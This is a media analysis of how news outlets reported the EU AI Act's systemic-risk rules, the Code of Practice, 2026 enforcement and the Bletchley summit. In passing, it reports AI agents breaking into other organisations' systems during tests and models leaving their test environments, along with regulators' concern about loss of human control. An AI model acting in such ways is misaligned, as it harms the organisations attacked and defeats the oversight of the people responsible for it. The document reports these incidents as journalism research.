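### The guidelines of 18 July

Eight days after the Code, the Commission issued guidelines on which companies and models the rules cover. Because the guidelines concerned the systemic-risk tier itself, journalists had to give some explanation of the term. Foo (2025), in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, gave the clearest one in any Reuters report. She wrote that the Commission defines these models as ones with "very advanced computing capabilities" and that they "could have a significant impact on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society".

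This is the second level of mention. The reader learns that something large could happen to health or safety but gets no example. Foo's wording follows the definition in Article 3(65), with three changes that all make it milder or less clear:

- The Act refers to "high-impact capabilities", meaning what a model can do. "Computing capabilities" sounds like a description of the hardware.
- The Act speaks of harm, while a "significant impact" on public health could be a new medicine.
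- The Act's list includes public security, which is the item closest to terrorism and cyber-attacks. Foo's list does not.

She probably shortened the definition for space, without meaning to soften it. The European Commission's background page on the guidelines was not much help either, since it said the duties were meant to make companies assess and reduce "the systemic risks presented by these models" but gave no examples of those risks.

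The same report lists the duty to protect a model against "theft and misuse". Foo was describing the security of the model, though a reader might take "misuse" as a reference to cyber offence. She wrote that the guidelines were meant to answer companies' complaints about the regulatory burden and to give them more clarity.

Other coverage of the guidelines had a similar emphasis. Techzine's *EU publishes guidelines for AI models with systemic risks* closely followed the Reuters report, including the list of companies and the fines. Crouse (2025), in *New EU AI Act Compliance Guide Released* on the technology site TechRepublic, wrote that the Act's new rules were there "to prevent systemic risks", which means little to readers who don't know the term. MLex's *EU Commission issues guidance on AI Act rules for general-purpose models* (2025) summarised the press release and then reprinted it,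 which suits lawyers who want the official wording.

According to an article in Tech Policy Press, the guidelines leave out AI models that specialise in biology, even ones trained with as much computing as a large language model. Such a model might design new pathogens or suggest changes that make a disease spread more easily. The article argues that EU regulators are right to worry that ChatGPT could help someone carry out a biological attack, but that the guidance overlooks systems built to work on viruses. A biologist could object that few people have the laboratory skills to use such a model, so a chatbot that coaches beginners might be the greater danger. Foo's report does not cover this concrete question of whom the rules would protect and from what.

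### Meta's refusal

Meta had signalled before publication that it would not sign the Code. It then refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act, and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, an item in The Batch, a newsletter from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI, quoted this last remark alongside the news that Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI would follow the Code.

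Meta's reported reasons do not distinguish between the Code's chapters. Readers of the coverage therefore could not tell whether Meta objected to the copyright rules but accepted testing for bioweapons, or thought the safety chapter was the worst part of the document. Reporters might have asked, but they would first have had to tell their readers that one of the three chapters was about weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control.

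The Batch explained the consequences of not signing better than the news agencies did. It told readers that companies that stayed out "must comply with the law nonetheless", possibly at greater cost. The Reuters reports of 10 and 31 July said only that companies that declined to sign would lose "legal certainty". A reader of those reports could easily have concluded that Meta had escaped the safety rules by refusing, when it had only declined one way of showing that it obeyed them. The Batch also explained systemic risk by quoting part of the Act's definition, which refers to a model's reach and its potential for negative effects.

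The tally has no report devoted to the refusal, so this reading rests on newsletters and on later stories that mention Meta in passing.

### xAI and the one chapter it signed

On 31 July xAI announced that it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter, which gave journalists an obvious reason to explain it. Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, reported the decision for Reuters in eight short paragraphs. She named the three chapters and explained that the Safety and Security chapter targets the most advanced models. She also quoted xAI's statement that it "supports AI safety" but considers other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and the copyright rules an over-reach.

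Shah did not say what the chapter guards against or use the term "systemic risk". Her report stays at the first level, with only the label "safety and security", which readers could have interpreted in several ways. Three weeks earlier, xAI had been in the news for Grok's antisemitic remarks, so readers might well have taken "AI safety" to mean a promise to stop the chatbot from insulting people.

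Shah was writing a brief item about a company's announcement, outside American business hours, and xAI did not mention the hazards in its statement either. But she could have named them in a clause no longer than the one Foo used on 10 July to list the products the chapter covers.

The Indian magazine Outlook Business (2025) rewrote the Reuters report and made it less accurate, describing xAI as supporting "AI risk measures" while "opting out of transparency and copyright mandates". xAI could not opt out of those mandates, which are law. The European Commission states on its page listing the signatories that xAI will have to show by other adequate means that it meets them.

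### Google, Mistral and the copyright frame

When Google agreed to sign, Reuters described parts of the Code other than the Safety and Security chapter. *Google to sign EU's AI code of practice despite concerns* explains that the Code gives companies certainty about requirements "such as issuing summaries of the content" used in training and obeying copyright law. The examples are accurate, but they come from the rules that apply to every general-purpose model. Someone who read this story and Shah's a day later would have had a fair idea of the copyright rules but would not have known what the chapter xAI preferred contained.

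Google's own statement shaped the coverage of its decision to sign, since a company's press statement is the nearest source for that kind of news. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google wrote that quick deployment of AI could add 8%, or €1.4 trillion, to Europe's economy each year by 2034, and that the Act and the Code risked slowing that deployment. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported the company's specific worries about copyright, slow approvals and trade secrets. The Commission had published its sentence about weapons almost three weeks earlier.

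Mistral's decision was more surprising, since the French company had just signed the open letter asking for a two-year delay. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported in *What the EU code of practice actually requires* that Mistral would sign and had called the rules "manageable". The newsletter thought this would make it much harder for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to push back. The remark shows that even writers with a close interest in AI safety followed the signatures as a contest over regulation.

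### 2 August

The tally has no news report about the Saturday when the duties began to apply, and earlier stories had given readers little reason to expect anything. Satariano (2025), *EU Unveils New Rules for Powerful AI Systems*, as printed in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, describes the rules as "voluntary to start", although only the Code was voluntary. The version excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre correctly describes them as "not enforceable until next year".

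Reuters made a similar error. Foo gave the correct dates on 10 July, but she wrote in her report on the guidelines that companies "have until August 2 next year to comply". Techzine repeated the error. Anyone who relied on either story would have thought that the makers of the most powerful models had another twelve months before they had to do any checks on them.

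## Coverage in 2026, after AI security incidents and the start of enforcement

On 31 July 2026 Reuters and AP both told readers that the systemic-risk tier concerned weapons or loss of control, which neither had done in July 2025. The Commission was about to gain the power to inspect general-purpose models and fine their developers, and its press release listed the hazards. In the same weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Either development could explain the change in coverage, and a story from the spring helps to separate their effects.

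### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find security flaws in software better than most people. The company gave access only to selected partners because it feared the model could make large-scale cyber-attacks more likely. Cyber offence is one of the four risks that signatories to the Code, including Anthropic, must assess, so the model gave reporters an example of what the systemic-risk tier was for.

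The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, which retells a Politico report, is mostly about access to the model. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model, and it could not test the model directly. The British government's AI Security Institute had already tested it. The article describes the Code as the channel through which the EU's AI Office keeps in touch with Anthropic. It reports the danger of AI-powered cyber-attacks but not that the Code required Anthropic to assess that danger, which puts it at the third level of mention.

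The same article quotes three people who had drafted the Code, but mentions that role only for Marietje Schaake, the former MEP. It introduces Yoshua Bengio as an "AI pioneer" and Daniel Privitera as the founder of a Berlin non-profit. Readers would have understood the two men's alarm about Mythos differently if they had known that both had written rules for this kind of model. Politico's original may have mentioned this.

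By May, coverage had shifted to finance. Reporter.gr's *ΕΕ*, a Greek item based on Bloomberg reporting, said that the economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, was talking to Anthropic about testing European companies and banks for weaknesses that Mythos might expose. EU finance ministers also wanted access. Kyriakos Pierrakakis, the Greek minister who chairs the eurozone's finance ministers, warned that advanced models might soon create potentially systemic challenges. Readers of financial news would have taken that as a threat to the banks, and the item does not mention the AI Act.

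Lawyers and policy analysts did connect the two. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, a legal note from June, treats Mythos as a case study of a model with systemic risk and cites the Act's concern with finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It compares such a model to a powerful jet engine that other companies can fit into many kinds of aircraft, and argues that Anthropic's limits on access resemble the staged release that the EU's guidance recommends. Farrell (2026) wrote in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, a Tech Policy Press commentary, that large-scale systemic risks from AI had "unmistakably arrived" and urged the EU to pair its legal powers with Britain's technical expertise. The tally excludes opinion pieces like his, and few general readers would have seen either text.

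Coverage still focused mainly on access in September, when the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing a later model, Mythos 5. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) opens with the tests and mentions concern over the model's hacking abilities. The headline of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) stresses the delay.

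### The incidents and the date in the law

In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

These disclosures came just before 2 August 2026 by coincidence, since the Act had fixed that date two years earlier. Journalists noticed the timing before the Commission publicly commented on it. On 28 July, Stan (2026) wrote in The Next Web article *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that, days after OpenAI's "rogue agent" had hacked Hugging Face, Brussels would gain the power to demand access to the most advanced models.

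Two days later, Soares (2026) explicitly linked the incident to the tier in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, published by Tech Policy Press. She reported that experts saw in the incident the risks of losing control of advanced AI and of models being used for cyber-attacks, both of which policymakers had long identified. She wrote that for European regulators it was a "real-world example" of the systemic risk that the Act was designed to address. This is the fourth level, and it appears in the sixth paragraph of a long article.

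Soares seems to have reached that conclusion independently of the Commission. The official she quoted promised a "constructive dialogue" with developers and did not describe any hazard. She also quoted the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, as saying that Europe had responded to the first autonomous intrusion on record with "silence".

Reports differ on how the Commission learned of the OpenAI incident. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, reported a complaint by Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, that the EU had found out from a company's blog post. But Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed them before the incidents became public. None of the reports in the tally resolves the contradiction.

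### Where Reuters and AP put the list

On 31 July the European Commission said in a press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, that developers of the most advanced models have to address "risks of large-scale harm". The release's examples begin with the Code's four compulsory risks, including chemical and biological incidents and loss of control, and end with threats to fundamental rights. The July 2025 press release listed fundamental rights first and left out cyber offence.

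The next sentence of the new release mentions risks that "have recently drawn public attention", including risks to European cybersecurity and the risk of AI acting outside human control. The Commission's press officers had therefore adapted their text to the incidents before most reporters wrote about enforcement.

Reuters covered a briefing by Commission officials that day and published at least two versions of the story. The Singapore broadcaster CNA ran the earlier one as *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. Its eight paragraphs cover the incidents, in which AI models hacked companies, and the need for developers to monitor their systems. The article ends with the duties on documentation, copyright and training data, which apply to every general-purpose model. It doesn't mention the systemic-risk tier or the list of hazards.

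The later version, Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), replaced that ending. In the text that The Indian Express printed, the ninth of ten paragraphs lists what developers of models with systemic risks must address: chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offences, manipulation and threats to basic rights. The tenth adds European cybersecurity and AI "acting outside human control". This passage reaches the fourth level because it tells readers what companies have to prevent, but it comes at the end, where editors usually cut when they shorten an agency story.

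AP gave the hazards more prominence. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), a report by Sam McNeil that ABC News and others carried, quotes the Commission's list in the fourth of twelve paragraphs, with "systemic risks" in quotation marks. That sentence alone would reach only the third level, because McNeil wrote that the regulations "also include" these risks, as if listing topics. But his headline and second paragraph present hacking, or "cyber threats to public infrastructure", as something the EU's enforcement team is there to stop. The report therefore reaches the fourth level for cyber offence but only the third for weapons and loss of control.

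AP's report on the final Code had offered little more than the label "safety and security". In 2026, AP named the hazards in the Commission's own words, near the top of its story.

The new reports also contained errors. McNeil wrote that the Act would come into force that Sunday, although it had been in force since 2024. Reuters gave a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of turnover, which applies to other parts of the Act. For developers of general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher, as the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) explains.

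Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, combined the two agencies' reports in a way that could easily mislead readers about the sequence of events. Under the question "Why is Europe tightening AI rules?" it answered that the timing came after the recent incidents. This connects the rules to a hazard more directly than anything in the agencies' reports, but the incidents caused neither the rules nor their timing. The list of weapons, cyber offences and AI outside "meaningful human control" comes in the eleventh of sixteen paragraphs, under a separate question about what would change on 2 August. The article adds nothing to the tally because it combines two wire reports.

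The Spanish version of AP's story, Independent en Español's *UE actuará contra deepfakes generados con IA, imágenes ilícitas y hackeos*, kept the whole list of risks, including biological incidents and loss of control, in the fourth paragraph, where AP had it.

### Labels first, hazards later

Other reports of 2 August relied on the press release without the briefing. Most began with other rules that took effect the same day, which require chatbots to identify themselves and companies to label deepfakes. The labels affected far more people directly, and the Commission had put them first.

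| Report | Opening subject | Where hazards linked to the tier appear | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares, Tech Policy Press | New enforcement powers | Fourth and sixth paragraphs | Hazard as reason |
| AP | New enforcement team | Headline; full list in fourth paragraph | Hazard as reason |
| Reuters, later version | Talks with OpenAI and Anthropic | Ninth and tenth paragraphs, the last two | Hazard as reason |
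| The Brussels Times | Labels | Seventh paragraph of 14 | Hazard as reason |
| StartupCafe | Labels | Seventh paragraph | Hazard as reason |
| Help Net Security | Start of enforcement | Ninth paragraph | Hazard as reason |
| Verdict | Labels | Thirteenth paragraph of 19 | Hazard as reason |
| Euronews | Start of enforcement | Passage on schools of thought about AI risk | Hazard named |

The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* do not mention the OpenAI or Anthropic incidents. They reach the fourth level only because they reproduce the Commission's paragraph. Verdict, a British business-technology site, shortened the paragraph and left out loss of control, arguably the most topical item that week.

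*Noi obligații AI Act au intrat în vigoare din 2 august 2026* (2026), from the Romanian site for entrepreneurs StartupCafe, copied almost the whole paragraph, including the remark about risks that had recently attracted attention, but translated "cyber offence" with a word for cybercrimes. Reuters made a similar change by writing "cyber offences". The plural sounds like breaches of criminal law, but the general meaning is the same because most such attacks are crimes.

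Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), written for security professionals, attributed the list to the Commission and quoted Virkkunen saying that the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale". Business Today (2026), an Indian magazine, also named weapons and loss of human control when describing the most advanced models, much further down the article than its explanation of the Act's general risk categories.

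Some coverage kept to consumer and business matters. *Europe starts enforcing AI Act rules* (Coulter, 2026), published by the start-up news site Sifted, began with labels and fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) named the Commission's powers in its headline but did not say what the Commission would inspect the models for. In late August, Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) discussed watermarks, the hidden marks that identify machine-made text and images, and what Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were doing about them.

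Luca Bertuzzi, who had covered the drafting of the Code for MLex, took a more unusual approach in an explainer for 2 August, Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). He sorted opinion on AI regulation into two schools. The "AI ethics" school worries about discrimination, privacy and human oversight. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, stresses "so-called existential risks", which Bertuzzi described as AI that helps to build nuclear or biological weapons, enables massive cyber-attacks or escapes human control.

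The passage names every part of the catastrophic-risk rationale, in plainer words than the Commission's. But it attributes the concern to effective altruism, so a reader could take the hazards for one faction's agenda, when they appear in the Code and in recital 110, which the EU's legislators adopted. Bertuzzi then suggested that the summer's incidents and the trouble over Mythos might push the Commission to use its scarce resources only on existential scenarios, and quoted a warning that it "must resist the temptation". This repeats a complaint from March 2025, when legislators objected that covering discrimination had become optional. The concern is fair for a small office, but the Code's compulsory list includes all the hazards he attributed to effective altruism and omits discrimination.

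### Virkkunen on human control

On 25 August Virkkunen told Yle, the Finnish public broadcaster, that the EU considered the loss of human control over AI one of the most serious security risks. Anadolu, the Turkish state news agency, reported the interview in English and Turkish. *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (Cakirtekin, 2026) mentions the hazard in its headline and first sentence, then reports that Virkkunen pointed to the AI Act, which requires developers to assess risks continuously. That puts the article at the fourth level. No report on the EU rules from 2023 or 2025 in the tally mentioned loss of control in its headline.

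The Turkish version, *AB, yapay zekanın insan kontrolünden çıkmasını ciddi güvenlik riski görüyor* (Şeker, 2026), also reported that she had mentioned recent cases of models leaving their test environments and causing harm to cybersecurity. The English version omits these cases, so its readers got a general warning without the events behind it.

Virkkunen had sounded different the year before. In July 2025, she told Reuters that the Commission's guidelines would support the smooth application of the Act (Çelebi, 2025). In October she gave an interview to Demokraatti, a Finnish Social Democratic paper, whose headline quotes her as wanting regulation to prevent bias in AI (*Suomalaiskomissaari Demokraatille*, 2025). She also talked about supercomputers, start-ups, industrial robots and medical diagnosis. The quotes she gave newspapers had changed by 2026, but interviewers choose the questions,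 so two interviews cannot prove that her own priorities changed.

She was still careful not to sound alarmed. Asked about AI beyond human control, she told Yle that she "wouldn't say I'm afraid of it" but that it was a risk the EU had taken into account.

### The information requests

By early October the AI Office had used one of its new powers to request information from OpenAI and Anthropic. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), in the German regional newspaper Rhein-Zeitung, reported this on 9 October under a headline about AI attacks. Its introduction puts cyber offence and loss of control first, beginning with "uncontrolled attacks" by artificial intelligence that worry experts. It then mentions possible consequences for technology companies and the Commission's questions. The introduction reaches at least the third level, and a reader would probably infer that the Commission was acting because of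 the attacks.

Five days later, Bertuzzi's Euronews report *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the requests as a test of the law. Bot Mutiny, a website that follows misbehaving AI agents, summarised the report in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). According to that summary, the AI Office acted because it found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. At a summit in Dublin, Virkkunen said that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that the Commission would take the steps needed to make companies follow the Act. She thus gave loss of control as a reason for enforcing the rules, which puts the story at the fourth level.

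Legal experts disputed whether the Act covers these incidents. Constantin (2026), writing for The Next Web, quoted Virkkunen in the headline, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, and described the AI Office as "investigating" the two companies, a stronger word than a request for information alone justifies. Bot Mutiny's summary from 19 October is the latest report in the tally.

### Events or officials

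The earliest articles are the best evidence that events made the hazards newsworthy. Stan and Soares connected the new powers to the OpenAI incident on 28 and 30 July, before the Commission issued its list. Reuters' first version on 31 July was about the hacks and contained no list of hazards. The headlines also support this. They mention hacking, "rogue" agents and loss of human control, all of which had just been in the news, but none mentions biological or chemical weapons.

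Mentions of weapons lower down in the articles support the other explanation. Neither company's disclosure concerned a weapon, so the security incidents cannot explain why AP, Reuters and a Romanian site for entrepreneurs all mentioned chemical, biological and nuclear incidents on the same weekend. All three took the list from the press release, in nearly the same words and order. The Brussels Times and Verdict named weapons without referring to any security incident, which shows that an official list was enough to prompt some reporters to mention them.

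The Commission's July 2025 release also named biological weapons and loss of control, but AP and Reuters used similar official material only in 2026, after the incidents. The comparison is imperfect, because the 2026 release had a fuller list and the news was about enforcement rather than a voluntary document.

The coverage of Mythos suggests that an event was not enough to get the press to explain the systemic-risk tier either. By April 2026, a European Commission web page explained that powerful models could enable large cyber-attacks. The Decoder and Reporter.gr covered Mythos, which its own developer considered dangerous in this way, but neither used it to explain the tier. The July coverage may have differed partly because OpenAI's agents had actually attacked someone, while Mythos was only a potential danger. But in July the Commission's press officers also applied the rule to the story,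 which reporters would have had to do themselves in April.

The two explanations therefore overlap. The press release refers to recent public attention, and Virkkunen cited the escapes from test environments when she warned about control. Officials responded to the events and reporters quoted the officials, while a few specialist journalists reached the same point on their own. Most likely, the incidents gave news agencies a reason to write about the danger, and the Commission determined which other dangers they mentioned alongside it.

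The collection probably overstates the change, because searches for reports about rogue AI and the AI Act favor reports that name a hazard and more easily miss stories about labels or fines. Seven of the eight enforcement reports in the table reached the fourth level, compared with four of the nine on the final Code, but both sets are small and gathered by hand, so the difference cannot show how much the press as a whole changed.

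### National newspapers

Evidence of change is much weaker for national newspapers than for agencies. The Turkish national daily Cumhuriyet put loss of control in its headline, *Yapay zekanın insan kontrolünden çıkması ciddi güvenlik riski oluşturuyor*, but it was printing text from the Anadolu news agency, and Turkey is outside the EU. The Rhein-Zeitung is a regional German paper, and its item also looks like agency copy. The Brussels Times, an English-language outlet in Belgium, followed the press release.

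The 2026 reports include none from *Le Monde*, *El País*, *Corriere della Sera* or a leading German daily. Smaller papers often print agency copy unaltered, so an agency can change their coverage within a day. A large newspaper with its own Brussels correspondent decides separately what to cover, and that correspondent might have named biological weapons in 2023 or still be writing mainly about deepfakes in 2026. Readers of those papers also saw news of the summer's AI incidents, whether or not anyone told them that a European law already covered such dangers.

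## Press coverage of the Bletchley Park summit, November 2023

On 1 and 2 November 2023, five weeks before negotiators reached their deal on the AI Act, the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups met at Bletchley Park to discuss "frontier" AI, roughly the models that the EU was about to put in its systemic-risk tier. On the first day, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It refers to "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and mentions "unintended issues of control" and special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

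Reports on the summit gave catastrophic risk far more prominence than reports on the AI Act deal did, often putting it in the headline. Most called the risk "existential" or "catastrophic" near the top but did not explain how AI could cause such harm.

The summit produced no rules, so the levels of mention need a small adjustment here. A press report reaches the fourth level if it gives a weapon, a cyber-attack or loss of control as the reason for the summit or the declaration. The phrase "existential threat" stays at the second level because it doesn't identify a hazard.

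### Headlines and opening lines

AP's *Nations pledge to work together to contain 'catastrophic' risks of artificial intelligence* (Chan and Lawless, 2023) used the declaration's strongest word, "catastrophic", in its opening sentence and reported in the next that some scientists thought frontier AI could threaten "humanity's very existence". AP's closing report, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* (Kinnard, 2023), led with British prime minister Rishi Sunak's claim that the summit's achievements would favour humanity.

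Several outlets built their stories around Elon Musk, who attended the first day. ITV News' *Elon Musk warns world to 'prepare for the worst' on AI* (2023) mentions his concern about a potential threat to humanity in its second paragraph. City A.M.'s *Elon Musk says AI one of the 'biggest threats' to humanity* is based on his interview with PA, the British news agency. Heren's *Elon Musk says AI is 'one of the biggest threats to humanity'* (2023), for the radio station LBC, reports much the same remarks. Duncan's *Elon Musk* (2023), for the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, begins with Musk's warning that AI could "spell the end of humanity". The headline of Channel 4 News' *AI safety summit* (2023) is a question about how the world can avoid a "tech catastrophe".

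Other reports led with diplomacy. Reuters' first story, by James and Suleiman (2023), *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, opened with an effort to boost cooperation on AI safety. A later Reuters story, which the South China Morning Post ran as *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023), says in its second paragraph that a warning of an "existential threat" had set governments racing to design safeguards. DW's *AI summit in UK seeks global consensus on mitigating risk* (2023) has nearly the same sentence about halfway down. It also says that more than 50 nations signed, almost twice the real number. In the Malaysian newspaper The Star's *UK, US, China sign AI safety pledge at UK summit* (2023), the opening sentence is about the "need for international action", and the "extreme risks" appear in a picture caption.

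Observers disagreed about which angle dominated the coverage. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary on the University of Southampton's website, described the headlines as largely about bringing China, the EU and the United States together. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the American think tank CSIS, concluded that the summit and Sunak's public conversation with Musk had pushed long-term risks to the front of the debate. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023) mentions reports that the United States had "upstaged" its host. None of the three supports its impression with a count of the coverage.

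Two further reports describe the same event differently. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*, written for computing professionals, lists cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as the declaration's main areas of risk. Context's *Britain's AI Summit* (2023), from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, includes fairness, privacy and a proposed citizens' assembly in its summary points.

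The levels in this table apply only to headlines and opening lines.

| Report | Subject of the headline | Strongest wording near the top | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and Lawless, AP | Pledge to contain "catastrophic" risks | Risk to "humanity's very existence" | Harm in general words |
| Kinnard, AP | Sunak's claim of success | "AI threats" to humanity | Harm in general words |
| ITV News | Musk's warning | Potential threat to humanity | Harm in general words |
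| City A.M., from PA | Musk's warning | "Existential risk" | Harm in general words |
| Duncan, The National | Musk's warning | "End of humanity" | Harm in general words |
| Channel 4 News | Avoiding a catastrophe | "Potentially existential threat" | Harm in general words |
| DW, 2 November | "Doomers" against tech bosses | "Existential risks" | Harm in general words |
| Reuters, in South China Morning Post | China, US and EU agree | "Existential threat" | Harm in general words |
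| James and Suleiman, Reuters | Signing of the declaration | "AI safety" | Term only |
| The Star | Signing of the pledge | "Extreme risks", in a caption | Term only |
| DW, 1 November | Search for consensus | "Potential threats" | Term only |
| Context | Five things to know | "AI safety" | Term only |
| ITPro | Approval of the declaration | Cybersecurity and biotechnology | Hazard named |

Eight of the thirteen reports on the summit reached the second level within a few lines, while nine of the sixteen on the AI Act deal stayed at the first level throughout. The events explain part of the difference, since a summit about danger will produce more alarming headlines than a law that mostly deals with other things. The documents also differed, as reporters at Bletchley had a declaration containing the word "catastrophic", while the December press releases named no hazard.

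DW is the only EU-based outlet in the table, so the table gives little evidence of how newspapers in Paris, Rome or Madrid interpreted the declaration, which the EU had signed. The table also has no report from the BBC or the Guardian.

### Weapons and loss of control in the coverage

Chan and Lawless mentioned massive cyberattacks and "AI-formulated bioweapons" in their fifth sentence, citing Kamala Harris, the US vice-president. She was arguing that governments should act on "the full spectrum" of risks, not only on such threats. Her examples of present harm were an elderly person who lost health cover because of a faulty algorithm and a woman whose abusive partner threatened her with faked photographs. Their report belongs at the third level because its headline is about catastrophe but it describes everyday harms in the most detail.

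Chan also wrote AP's story on the AI Act deal five weeks later, in which bioweapons appeared near the bottom, in the eighteenth paragraph. They had appeared near the top of his summit story. The summit had produced a general promise to cooperate, whereas the deal imposed actual duties on companies.

The declaration made vague coverage easy because it never uses the word "weapon". It names fields of research where harm might arise, and readers have to infer that "biotechnology" refers to something like an engineered virus. Some of its language may have softened before the summit. About two weeks earlier, Fortune (2023) quoted proposed wording that companies should measure and monitor "potentially dangerous" capabilities, which the final text calls "potentially harmful". Recital 110 of the AI Act is much clearer because it mentions chemical and biological weapons directly.

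Sunak had been plainer than the document his government produced. The week before, he warned that AI in the wrong hands could lead to chemical and biological weapons, according to *AI summit* (2023), an opinion piece on the website of the radio station LBC. The tally leaves out opinion pieces, but this one told a general audience about the weapons risk more directly than any of the thirteen news reports did in their opening lines.

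DW's second report, of 2 November, mentions loss of control. It quotes Musk telling Reuters that he was not sure people could control something far more intelligent than themselves, and describes Yoshua Bengio's worry about systems that would not behave as instructed. The report names the hazard without making it the reason for the summit, so it reaches the third level. It also quotes a British government summary of an "existential threat" to democracy, human rights and equality. Harris used the word in a similar way when she said that present harms "feel existential" to the people who suffer them. At Bletchley, "existential" could therefore mean human extinction or an unfair benefits decision, and counting the word alone would mix the two.

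### The Financial Times on the Chinese scientists

Just before the summit, the Financial Times reported that several Chinese academics planning to attend had signed a warning about an "existential risk to humanity". They included Andrew Yao, whom the newspaper called one of China's most prominent computer scientists. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a page on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the scientists' statement and passages from the newspaper's article.

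The statement came out of a meeting in October at Ditchley Park, another English country house. Bengio, Yao, the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened it, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's release of the same title (2023). The signatories warned that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and saw a serious risk that future systems would "escape human control altogether". They asked governments to require registration of models above a certain capability and independent audits of the most advanced ones. They also wanted developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

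The passages from the Financial Times include most of these demands but neither of the two hazards. The newspaper also made the warning more certain by reporting that AI "will" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, when the scientists had written that it "may".

In its report, the Financial Times wrote that the scientists' proposals focused more on existential risk than the EU's proposed AI Act did, and described the Act as protecting "rights such as privacy". This was a fair summary of the bill, because its systemic-risk tier did not yet exist in its agreed form. Five weeks later the tier was part of the deal, but the Financial Times still mentioned existential risk only as the subject of the British summit, in contrast to the Act.

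### How the reports presented Bengio

Chan and Lawless listed Bengio among the attendees as one of the "godfathers" of AI. They quoted him on open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. He said that people could adapt such a model "for malicious purposes" and saw a conflict between openness and security. Chan and Lawless did not mention his fear of losing control of AI.

DW gave Bengio much more space. He told its reporter that the summit was a "historic moment" because governments were beginning to take the risks of AI seriously, and that models due in 2024 might already be very dangerous. He wanted companies to have to show that a model was safe before they could build it. Asked what kept him awake at night, he mentioned the fragility of democracy. Reports of his appointment to the EU's drafting group a year later called him a pioneer but did not mention these views.

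On 2 November the British government announced that Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science on frontier AI. According to the government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), he would chair the writing group, with an advisory panel of experts from the participating countries. This was the start of the international scientific report that several of the Code's drafters later worked on. Chan and Lawless had published their story the day before, and DW did not mention the appointment. Journalists covering Bletchley treated it as a minor item beside Musk, who was in the headlines of ITV, City A.M., LBC and The National.

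### Counting "existential risk" in newspapers

On 8 June 2023, five months before the summit, Brigitte Nerlich searched the news database Nexis for items containing "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". She found over 2,000 in English-language news since 2005 and about 200 in British newspapers since 2007, with a clear rise from around 2017. She describes the search in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023), a post on a University of Nottingham blog.

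Her search shows that the phrase was well established in Britain before the government planned its summit. The most recent headline she found, from The Times, was "US will join Sunak summit to rein in 'existential' AI risk", so at least one newspaper was framing the summit around existential risk by June. The British articles repeatedly featured the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and, from 2015, Musk. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton joined them in 2023.

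Nerlich's counts cannot show how prominent the subject was. She gives no total for articles about AI, so her 200 articles could be a large share of the coverage in some years or a tiny one. She doesn't mention removing reprints of agency stories, and she counts an article whether it is entirely about extinction or uses the phrase once to dismiss it.

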